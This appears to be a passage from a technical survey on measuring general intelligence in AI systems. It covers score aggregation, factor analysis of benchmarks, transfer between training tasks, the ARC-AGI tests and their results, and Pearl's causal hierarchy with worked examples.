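Removing a single obstacle can greatly improve a system's score. The AGI Society reports that on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard test software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Most of the points it missed with the standard software were therefore due to lost reasoning rather than an inability to solve the puzzles.

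Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn against relying on the sum. An AI with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, they write, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a family of averages that runs from a sum to a weakest part. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the average is

((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ)/*n*)^(1/*p*).

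When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product, and as *p* falls toward minus infinity it becomes the lowest score. Fourati takes the mean of the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4 then drops from 27 percent to 7, and GPT-5 from 58 to 24. (The GPT-5 scores he used added up to one point more than those in the table.)

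These figures depend on an arbitrary choice. The geometric mean of any set of scores that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number. Using the scores in the table, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15 percent if the replacement is a millionth of full marks, and about 39 percent if it is a hundredth. We can't learn anything about GPT-5's memory from either number. Fourati also points out that 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle set, where two versions scored about 10 and 18 percent. But this is weak support for the 24 percent figure, because a share of puzzles solved and a share of human ability are on different scales.

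The choice of rule for combining scores matters most for deciding what to improve. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 3 points, its total would rise from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to 54 percent. Three more points for vision would also raise the total to 60 but leave the geometric mean at zero.

### Is there one ability behind the scores?

Both rules assume that there are ten separate abilities to combine. If the abilities always rose and fell together, one number would describe a system almost as well as ten.

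Psychologists use factor analysis to examine how mental abilities are related. If people who do well on one of five tests usually do well on the others, a single number for each person will predict most of the results. Factor analysis finds the number or few numbers that best account for the differences in scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people's results on very different mental tests are positively correlated, and he proposed that one general factor, *g*, lies behind them. Such a factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance, a measure of how widely scores are spread.

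The share depends on the average correlation between tests, *r*, and the number of tests, *K*. When all the correlations are equal, the largest factor accounts for

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*

of the variance. With five tests and no correlation, that is 1/5, or 20 percent, so even unrelated tests produce a "largest factor" of some size. With an average correlation of 0.71, it is 3.84/5, or about 77 percent.

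Several researchers have treated AI models as the test takers and benchmarks as the tests. Ryan Burnell, the first author of the DeepMind list, led an early study in 2023. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) summarizes that study and a larger one by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzes public results for 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collects results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics.

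| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell's 2023 study | 29 | Tasks from one large collection | Three factors instead of one |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, adjusted for release date | 19 | 5 | 77% |

A general factor therefore accounts for most of the differences between models, a larger share than it usually does among people. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single general factor, but it didn't fully explain the correlation between two benchmarks that both contain mathematics.

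Part of the general factor reflects progress over time, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Release date alone explained between 47 and 72 percent of the variance on each of Krakauer's five benchmarks. When he removed that trend, the general factor shrank from 90 to 77 percent, which is still large.

Krakauer also thinks the general factor is weakening as models specialize. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among the next seven, and 64 percent among the four newest. He acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a trend. The decline could also occur without specialization. When the best models all score close to the maximum on a benchmark, the remaining differences are small and partly due to chance, so correlations fall.

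His other evidence for specialization needs similar care. After he subtracted the general factor, the correlations between benchmarks were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. But subtracting that factor is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, which alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Harder mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic problems with programming.

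### What a general factor leaves open

A strong general factor doesn't show that one mechanism produces all the abilities. New cars have better brakes, headlights and radios than cars from 1970, so a factor analysis of cars from both periods would find a strong general factor of car quality. Brakes and radios work independently, but manufacturers improved both over the same years, just as AI developers have enlarged their models and collected more data of every kind. Krakauer adds that most language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which could also make their scores rise together.

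Psychologists have offered similar explanations for *g*. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear when each test draws on a different but overlapping sample of many small abilities. Other researchers have proposed that abilities start out separate and help one another develop. In both explanations, *g* summarizes how well someone performs but doesn't cause it.

Factor analysis also can't detect a weakness that all the test takers share. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, so a test of memory storage would show no difference between them, even if lacking it held both back badly.

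A person and a machine with the same test score may be limited by different things. Haznitrama and colleagues gave language models and 11 people a game in which a token is hidden in one of several boxes. The player opens boxes until they find the token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held it yet. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves. Models could always see their earlier moves, but GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw the boxes only as images, and 0.99 when the same information also came as text. People had trouble remembering and GPT-5 had trouble using what it saw in the images, but either problem would lower a score labeled "working memory".

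*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ascription fallacy" for the error of inferring a human-like mechanism from human-like results. Its main example is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million decisions by people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts such decisions well, and its developers presented it as a step toward a unified theory of the mind. On one well-known learning task, Da Pelo and colleagues obtained comparable results from ordinary language models that received a description of the task but no training on it. So predicting what people do doesn't require thinking as they do.

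To find out whether two abilities share a mechanism, researchers have to intervene in a system rather than compare many systems. For example, they could disable part of a network and test whether both abilities get worse.

### From "humans have it" to "general intelligence needs it"

The lists take capabilities from people, or from theories about people, and treat them as requirements for machines. But a capability that most people have is not always necessary for general intelligence. A person deaf from birth, for example, is no less generally intelligent, but would lose most of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten points for hearing and two more for remembering sounds. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense, and think some features of human thinking probably don't matter for AI.

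A machine may also need to perform consistently when it repeats a task, an ability that none of the lists includes. In Haznitrama and colleagues' box game, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of an easy version, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so it did well on some runs and badly on others. Nobody could give such a system a job that depended on this skill. Burnell and colleagues treat variation between runs as a source of measurement error. The lists may omit consistency partly because intelligence tests measure how people differ. If all healthy adults have an ability to about the same degree, it creates almost no differences in scores, and factor analysis will not find it.

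Whether an ability is necessary also depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI must match people on every cognitive task, then every human cognitive ability is necessary by definition, including the ability to tell two rhythms apart. Adams and colleagues prefer the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's goal of a system that can learn to do most of the work people do for pay. Under that definition, one has to examine which abilities each job requires. For example, good hearing is necessary for tuning pianos but not for most accounting.

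It is just as uncertain whether any of the lists is sufficient. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a score of 100 points, which makes their list sufficient by definition. Burnell and colleagues would want to examine a system further even if it outperformed 99 percent of people on all ten faculties, because no practical sample of people covers everything that humans can do. They also say that researchers still have to establish how a weakness in each faculty affects real work.

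Laird and Wray thought one of the best ways to improve such a list was to build agents and test them on a variety of real tasks to see whether the listed requirements are necessary and sufficient. They warned that a design that meets some requirements may be impossible to extend to the rest. The abilities also have to belong to the same system, which is easy to forget when a company announces several achievements at once. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. OpenAI said a more capable internal model had generated the proposed proof and Astra had only formalized and verified it. The proof was still awaiting independent scrutiny when the AGI Society wrote about it that September.

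## Transfer between tasks and to new ones

A single system can have many abilities that do nothing for one another. Someone could store a thousand separate networks on one computer, add a program that picks the right one, and have a system that does a thousand tasks although learning one never helped with another. To measure transfer, the effect that learning one task has on another, researchers train one copy of a model on task A and then on task B, and another copy on B alone, with the same data and computing for B:

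transfer from A to B = (score on B after learning A, then B) − (score on B after learning B alone).

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, made this comparison using reinforcement learning on a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The model scored 38.3 percent on hard science questions after training on science alone and 40.8 percent if it had trained on mathematics first, a transfer of +2.5 points. Transfer from science to mathematics was negative. The model scored 82.8 percent on mathematics after training on mathematics alone, but 77.8 percent if it had trained on science first. The 2.5-point gain, measured on a few hundred questions, may be partly chance, but the 5-point loss is harder to attribute to chance.

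Coping with a task unlike any seen before is a different ability from transferring what was learned on earlier tasks. A program that tries every path can solve a maze it has never seen without having learned anything from earlier mazes.

### How tasks help or hurt each other in training

In multitask training, one network learns several tasks from mixed data, and the examples for every task change the same parameters. Each task's gradient is the direction of parameter change that increases the network's error, or loss, on that task fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction reduces the loss fastest.

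Suppose a network has only two parameters, and the best direction is (3, 1) for translation and (−1, 2) for chess. Multiplying a step's direction by a task's best direction, number by number, and adding the results shows how much a small step lowers that task's loss. For a chess step, the result for translation is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, so a step of size ε raises the translation loss by ε. A step along the sum of the two directions, (2, 3), lowers the translation loss by 9ε and the chess loss by 4ε. Each task improves slightly less than it would with a step for that task alone, which would lower its loss by 10ε for translation or 5ε for chess. The conflict does more damage when the network trains on the tasks one after another, because no translation steps then offset the chess steps.

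Adding the directions can also fail if one is much larger than the other. If the translation direction were (30, 10), the sum would be (29, 12), and a step along it would raise the chess loss by 5ε. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta et al., 2025) found that some tasks produce much larger gradients than others during reinforcement learning, and that the model doesn't necessarily learn more from them.

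*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) proposed removing the part of each gradient that opposes the other. When the product **g**₁·**g**₂ is negative, the method replaces **g**₁ with

**g**₁ − (**g**₁·**g**₂/|**g**₂|²) **g**₂

and changes **g**₂ in the same way. In the example, this gives (28, 14) and (−0.7, 2.1), and a step along their sum lowers the chess loss by 4.9ε while still improving translation.

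How much real tasks conflict depends on the tasks and the kind of training. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written solutions. A small model's score on logic puzzles fell from 31 to 15 percent after supervised training on mathematics, but was 33 percent after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The parameter changes that reinforcement learning made for different tasks were almost exactly perpendicular, so they hardly interfered. This doesn't explain why reinforcement learning on mathematics also raised the science score from 34.9 to 42.5 percent, since a small step perpendicular to a task's gradient should leave the loss on that task about the same.

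Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, found frequent conflicts between mathematics and open-ended chat, even with reinforcement learning. A model trained on chat after mathematics scored 9.6 points lower at chat than one trained only on chat. In the reverse order, the loss in mathematics was 1.3 points. Mathematics training made the model's outputs less varied, while chat training made them more varied, so a model that learned mathematics first began chat training with less varied outputs. Zhu and colleagues' tasks all had answers that a program could check, which may be why they conflicted less. When Cai and colleagues removed conflicts separately within each part of the network, average scores rose by more than 4 points over ordinary mixed training.

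### Gato and transfer between robots

DeepMind's Gato was an early attempt to build one network for very different tasks. In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed, Żołna and colleagues trained it on text and images, and taught it to imitate specialized programs on 604 control tasks, including video games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Using the same 1.18 billion parameters for every task, it reached at least half the expert score on more than 450 of the control tasks.

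To test whether training on some tasks helped with others, Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of the training data. They gave several versions of a smaller Gato a limited number of demonstrations of each task. One version had already trained on all the other data, one only on tasks from the same family, and one only on text and images, while the last had no earlier training.

- On two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole and assembling parts, training on everything worked best and training on the same family came second. Text and images gave no benefit on the first and did harm on the second.
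- On a task that involved collecting apples in a 3D world, training on the same family was already enough to approach the maximum score. Text and images helped too, perhaps because the scenes looked fairly natural.
- On the Atari game *Boxing*, the version with no earlier training seemed to do best. Reed and colleagues suspected that the game looked too different from everything else.

A network of Gato's full size trained only on Atari games beat the average human on 44 of them, while Gato did so on 23. Gato used the same number of parameters for hundreds of other tasks as well, so a larger network might have closed the gap. But Gato is much better evidence that one network can do many tasks than that training on some tasks improves performance on others.

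Gato's clearest success at transfer was between two very similar tasks on a real robot arm. In all its earlier stacking data, the arm put a red block on a blue one. After further training that included 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, Gato succeeded at the new task 60 percent of the time, while a network trained on it from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts.

*RoboCat* (2023) describes a later DeepMind agent that controlled several types of robot. People demonstrated a new task a small number of times by operating the robot remotely, and the agent then practiced alone to collect more data. Showing that experience with one robot helps with another would require comparing the agent with a version that had never controlled the other robots, because one network can control several robots without transfer between them.

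### Does learning mathematics improve anything else?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that most models' gains had not transferred to other subjects. The type of training predicted which models' gains transferred. In a controlled experiment, they trained the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics in different ways. Reinforcement learning raised its programming score from 29.7 to 40.6 percent, while supervised training on step-by-step solutions lowered its programming score from 29.7 to 21.9 percent and its instruction-following score from 69.2 to 42.3 percent.

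The benefits of reinforcement learning depended on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The table gives percentage scores before and after training.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
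| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Mathematics training made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, and did the opposite to Gemma.

Some apparent transfer may come from how researchers test the model before training it. Both teams gave Qwen3-14B-Base the same planning test, but Huan and colleagues recorded a starting score of 10.7 percent and Cheng and colleagues 54.3 percent. After training on mathematics, the scores were almost the same, at 65.4 and 66.1 percent. Mathematics therefore seems to have improved planning by 55 points in one study and 12 in the other, mostly because the starting scores differed. A model that has only been pretrained often produces the right answer in a form the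 test doesn't accept, and almost any further training can correct that.

Cheng and colleagues also collected 16 of Qwen's solutions to each of 240 questions, before and after training, and had a language model sort them by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 percent of the later solutions used a method that did not appear among the earlier ones for the same question, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the model couldn't have used it before. On one set of competition problems, the success rate for single attempts rose from about 16 to 33 percent after training, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90 to 83 percent.

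Their explanation is that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use the methods that earned rewards. This helps with another task if the same methods work there, and hurts if the task needs a method the model now rarely uses. The explanation also fits the different results for Qwen and Gemma, which may have tended to use different methods from the start.

The useful habit is easier to see in programming. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 Code with reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming tasks. It improved on all six external programming benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 points. On one of them, the model's typical failed attempt before this training already passed 86 percent of the tests for the feature it had to build. After training, it missed fewer requirements and broke less existing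 code. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it had learned more about how to finish work than about programming. They work for Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks.

All six benchmarks are still about programming, so earlier work by the same group is a better test of distant transfer. In that work, training a model on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised its score on one of the six benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro, from 20.5 to 26.3 percent.

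### Chollet's measure of intelligence

A high score shows that a system has a skill, but not how much practice it needed. DeepMind's AlphaZero played millions of games against itself to master chess, far more than a person could play in a lifetime. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills it was not prepared for. On this view, a system is more intelligent if it needs less built-in knowledge and less experience to learn equally unfamiliar tasks.

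In each puzzle of Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, a few pairs of colored grids show a pattern before and after some change, and the test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas, such as symmetry and the persistence of objects. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

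ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The designers kept 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the 25 public ones.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the player takes:

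*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²,

where *a* is the AI's number of actions and *h* is the number a fairly good human tester took. Thinking is free, and only moves in the game count. An AI that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets (10/100)², or 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and the total for a game cannot exceed 100 percent. Squaring makes low scores hard to interpret, because an AI that finished every level with five times the human number of actions would get only 4 percent.

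ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI-3 test, counts a game as solvable by humans if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent.

### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 (Chollet and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). The winner of that year's public competition, which limited teams' computing power, scored 24 percent. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent (ARC Prize, cited in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Progress was even faster on ARC-AGI-3, for which the same article gives the model's results.

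| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between moves and summarizes old parts of a long record instead of deleting them. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. ARC Prize told The Decoder in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But the adapted setup contains no hints about the games, and people who play them don't forget their reasoning after every move. The adapted setup is therefore the better guide to whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, while the standard setup also tests how well the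 model takes notes.

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels in the adapted setup. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it could solve the games.

### Transfer or training for the test?

A model could do well on ARC-AGI-3 because it has learned general ways of exploring and planning, or because it has practiced on thousands of similar games. According to a comment on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, Chollet predicted that a leading model would master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how directly developers targeted it, and later said that it had taken about half that time.

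Some models have probably had targeted practice on the older puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct color for each number in a grid, although the prompt had not mentioned the colors or the name of the test. It had evidently seen such puzzles in training. Developers can also generate millions of new puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train models on the results. A model that has practiced on enough variations may be able to solve the test puzzles without working out anything new.

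ARC-AGI-3 is harder to practice for, since most of its games are private and differ from the public ones. Software designed for particular games also transfers poorly to others. With software designed around three public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one other game but stayed at 0 on another. A near-perfect score across the private games therefore requires more than a few tricks made for the public ones.

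Still, developers could build their own collection of games with hidden rules, and outsiders can't inspect the training data of a closed model. Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none". One would expect this if extensive practice had made exploring such games routine, though the model could still do some of its thinking in its visible notes.

The scoring doesn't settle the question, because it counts actions within a game but not practice before it, while Chollet's definition counts both. If two models each finish a game in 20 moves, but one has practiced on a million similar games and the other has never seen any, they get the same ARC-AGI-3 score even though the second is much more intelligent by Chollet's definition. The score also leaves out computing costs. Astra's run, which scored 99.9 percent, cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly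 $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one without any data resembling these games, and compare their scores. This would be expensive, and only a developer could do it. A cheaper check is to test the model on unfamiliar games in other formats. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended, although it scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. *Slay the Spire 2* has a well-known predecessor, so it was not entirely unfamiliar, but the success suggests that the low ARC-AGI-3 score understated what the model could do in a new game.

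Even if nobody trained for the test, it covers a narrow kind of novelty. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC Prize itself doesn't describe Astra as AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### What has become easy and what is still hard

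Language models now improve readily at subjects that their pretraining covered well, even when the later training is about something else. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on science, logic or puzzles raised the mathematics score by 18 to 24 points, nearly as much as training on mathematics did. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on chat prompts, with another model grading the answers, improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. The likely explanation is that the model had already learned much of the mathematics in pretraining, and that almost any reward for good answers makes it use that knowledge more reliably.

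Transfer is much weaker for tasks that pretraining covered less. Yang and colleagues' model solved about 21 percent of a set of logic puzzles before reinforcement learning. It solved 30 percent after reinforcement learning on mathematics, but 98 percent after training on logic puzzles. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a similar division among six subjects. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved with training on other subjects, while performance in logic, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly with training on the same subject.

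Transfer to tasks without a clear right answer is also difficult. *Where and What to Reward?* found that open-ended writing improved only when a model graded the answers during training, and improved more when the training prompts were open-ended too. When a program checked for correct answers instead, progress stopped early regardless of the prompts. Developers therefore can't rely on mathematics training to improve writing.

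## Causal inference

Causal inference is working out what would happen if an action were taken, or what would have happened if events had been different. A program trained on many photographs of streets could use fire engines to find burning houses, but it would be wrong to infer that keeping fire engines away would prevent fires. A skill that relies on such correlations can fail in a new setting where they no longer hold.

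### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) labels association, intervention and counterfactual. For a drug, they might be:

- Association: how many of the people who took the drug survived?
- Intervention: how many people would survive if we gave everyone the drug?
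- Counterfactual: would the people who died without the drug have survived if they had taken it?

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, work out the answers for an invented disease. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to it. Resistant people always survive if they take the drug, and everyone else who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70 percent of resistant people and 30 percent of the others survive. Doctors can't see who is resistant, but only resistant people develop high blood pressure, and doctors usually give the drug to patients who have it. In a population of 10,000, the expected numbers are:

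| Group | People | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant, took the drug | 2,150 | 2,150 |
| Not resistant, took the drug | 750 | 0 |
| Resistant, no drug | 350 | 245 |
| Not resistant, no drug | 6,750 | 2,025 |

The drug looks excellent at the level of association. Of the 2,900 people who took it, 74 percent survived, compared with 32 percent of the 7,100 who didn't.

Intervention gives the opposite answer. If doctors gave everyone the drug, only the 2,500 resistant people, or 25 percent, would survive. If they gave it to nobody, 40 percent would. The drug looked good because most of the people who took it were resistant. The doctors' actual practice is better than either policy, since 44 percent of the population survives.

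The counterfactual question is how many of the 4,830 people who died without the drug would have survived with it. Of these, 105 were resistant, so about 2 percent would have survived. No experiment could test this directly, because nobody can treat people who have already died. Of the 2,270 people who survived without the drug, 89 percent would have died if they had taken it.

Pearl defines these quantities exactly with a structural causal model, which has a formula for calculating each variable from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model. In the example, one formula describes how doctors decide who gets the drug. The do-operator, written do(*X* = *x*), replaces the formula for *X* with the fixed value *x* and leaves the other formulas unchanged. P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) is the probability of *Y* in the altered model, whereas P(*Y* | *X* = *x*) is the probability of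 *Y* among cases where *X* happened to be *x*. To answer a counterfactual question, one uses what actually happened to infer the likely background factors, such as resistance, and then runs the altered model with those factors.

### The kidney-stone data

Real medical data can mislead in the same way. The following cure rates, published in 1986, are for removing kidney stones by open surgery (treatment A) and by a less invasive procedure (treatment B).

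| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better on both small and large stones, but B did better overall, a reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox. It occurred because doctors used A mostly for large stones, which are harder to treat.

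To estimate what would happen if every patient had the same treatment, one can weight the two cure rates by how common each size is among all 700 patients. Small stones made up 51 percent and large ones 49 percent, so the estimates are:

- Treatment A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833
- Treatment B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

After this adjustment, A is better by about five percentage points. The general rule is the adjustment formula,

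P(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *z*) P(*z*),

where the sum runs over all values of *z*, here the two stone sizes. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) uses the same formula for the effect of giving aspirin to every patient with a headache. The unadjusted cure rate has P(*z* | *x*) in place of P(*z*), so it counts large stones more heavily for A than for B.

The formula is correct only if, among patients with stones of the same size, those who got A and those who got B don't differ in any other way that affects recovery. If doctors tended to choose B for frail patients, for example, the adjusted figure for B would be too low. The treatment must also have no effect on *z*, and each stone-size group must include some patients who got A and some who got B.

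We can't determine from the numbers alone whether these conditions hold, because the same 700 results can support opposite conclusions depending on how they came about. Suppose the two rows described blood pressure a week after treatment instead of stone size, and doctors had assigned treatments by tossing a coin. The treatment could then have affected which row a patient ended up in, and adjusting for blood pressure would remove part of the treatment's effect. The unadjusted comparison would be the right one, and B would be better.

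### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove, in their causal hierarchy theorem, that data from one level of the hierarchy almost never settle all questions at the next. Here "almost never" means that exceptions exist, but a causal model with randomly chosen probabilities has zero chance of being one. Neither more data of the same kind nor more computing power helps. Philosophers and statisticians know the idea by Nancy Cartwright's motto "no causes in, no causes out".

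Observation alone doesn't determine what an intervention would do. Suppose half of a hospital's patients take a pill and recover, while the other half don't take it and don't recover. The pill may cure everyone who takes it, or it may do nothing and doctors may offer it only to patients who are about to recover anyway. Both explanations fit the observations, but if the doctors gave the pill to everyone, all the patients would recover in the first case and only half in the second.

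Experiments also leave counterfactual questions open. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) describes a model that can be read as a drug trial. Half of the patients survive only if they take the drug, and the other half survive only if they don't. A randomized trial would find 50 percent survival in both groups, as it would for a drug that did nothing. The trial shows only that the share of patients the drug saves is somewhere between zero and a half.

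The theorem allows causal inference from observation when one adds assumptions. The kidney-stone calculation, for example, combines data with a belief about how doctors chose treatments. Ibeling and Icard mention that one can also work out the whole causal model from observation alone if no hidden factor affects two variables at once, all effects are linear, and the random variation doesn't follow a bell curve. They compare the situation to the no-free-lunch theorem, because in both cases learning depends on assumptions. They also prove that experimental data can't verify any assumption strong enough to let one infer counterfactuals from experiments in general.

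The theorem also doesn't show that a model trained on text is limited to associations, because much of what people write is about causes. A medical article may report that survival rose by ten points in a randomized trial, and a model that learns this has learned the result of an intervention. It can't learn a drug's effect this way if nobody has tested the drug or written about it. For that, it needs the results of new experiments or assumptions, such as that similar drugs have similar effects. A system that acts and observes the results, as in reinforcement learning, collects its own data at the second level.

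### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behavior doesn't require an internal model, because a robot can keep checking the world directly. Others have thought that general intelligence requires causal reasoning. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of the second view for agents that cope with changed conditions.

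Their agent makes one decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and on the state of its environment. It learns that something in the environment has changed, for instance that someone has fixed a variable at a certain value, and chooses accordingly. Its regret is the amount by which its average score falls short of the best possible one. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The agent's regret stays below a limit, δ, for every change in a very large set. The set covers changes to any variable in the environment and random mixtures of them.
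- The best decision depends on what the environment is like.
- The decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine the score.

If δ is zero, then in almost all such tasks an outsider who knows the scoring rule can use the agent's decisions alone to work out the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The outsider can also work out the probabilities for every variable that influences the score. If δ is small, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links.

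The proof depends on finding the point where the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Compared with leaving it at home, taking it gains 3 points if it rains and loses 1 point if it doesn't. We want to know the chance of rain, *p*, after someone has turned a barometer's needle to "storm" by hand. We tell the agent that this has happened with probability *q*, and that otherwise something has made certain that the day will be dry. On average, taking the umbrella then gains

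*q*(3*p* − (1 − *p*)) − (1 − *q*) = 4*pq* − 1.

An agent with no regret therefore starts taking the umbrella when *q* reaches 1/(4*p*). If it switches at *q* = 0.5, then *p* is 0.5. We can repeat this with the needle turned to "fair". If the agent switches at the same point, turning the needle has no effect on the rain.

An agent that relied on association would do worse. If it had learned that rain follows 90 percent of "storm" readings, it would switch at about 0.28 and wrongly take an umbrella whenever *q* was between 0.28 and 0.5. To do well under all such changes, an agent has to make decisions that reflect what causes what.

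Making good decisions after changes to every variable is a very demanding standard, and no real system has met it. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes must still have some causal knowledge, though less of it. They also point out that an agent can't learn a causal model from training data that don't contain enough information to identify one. The third assumption excluded most robots, because a robot's actions change its surroundings. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

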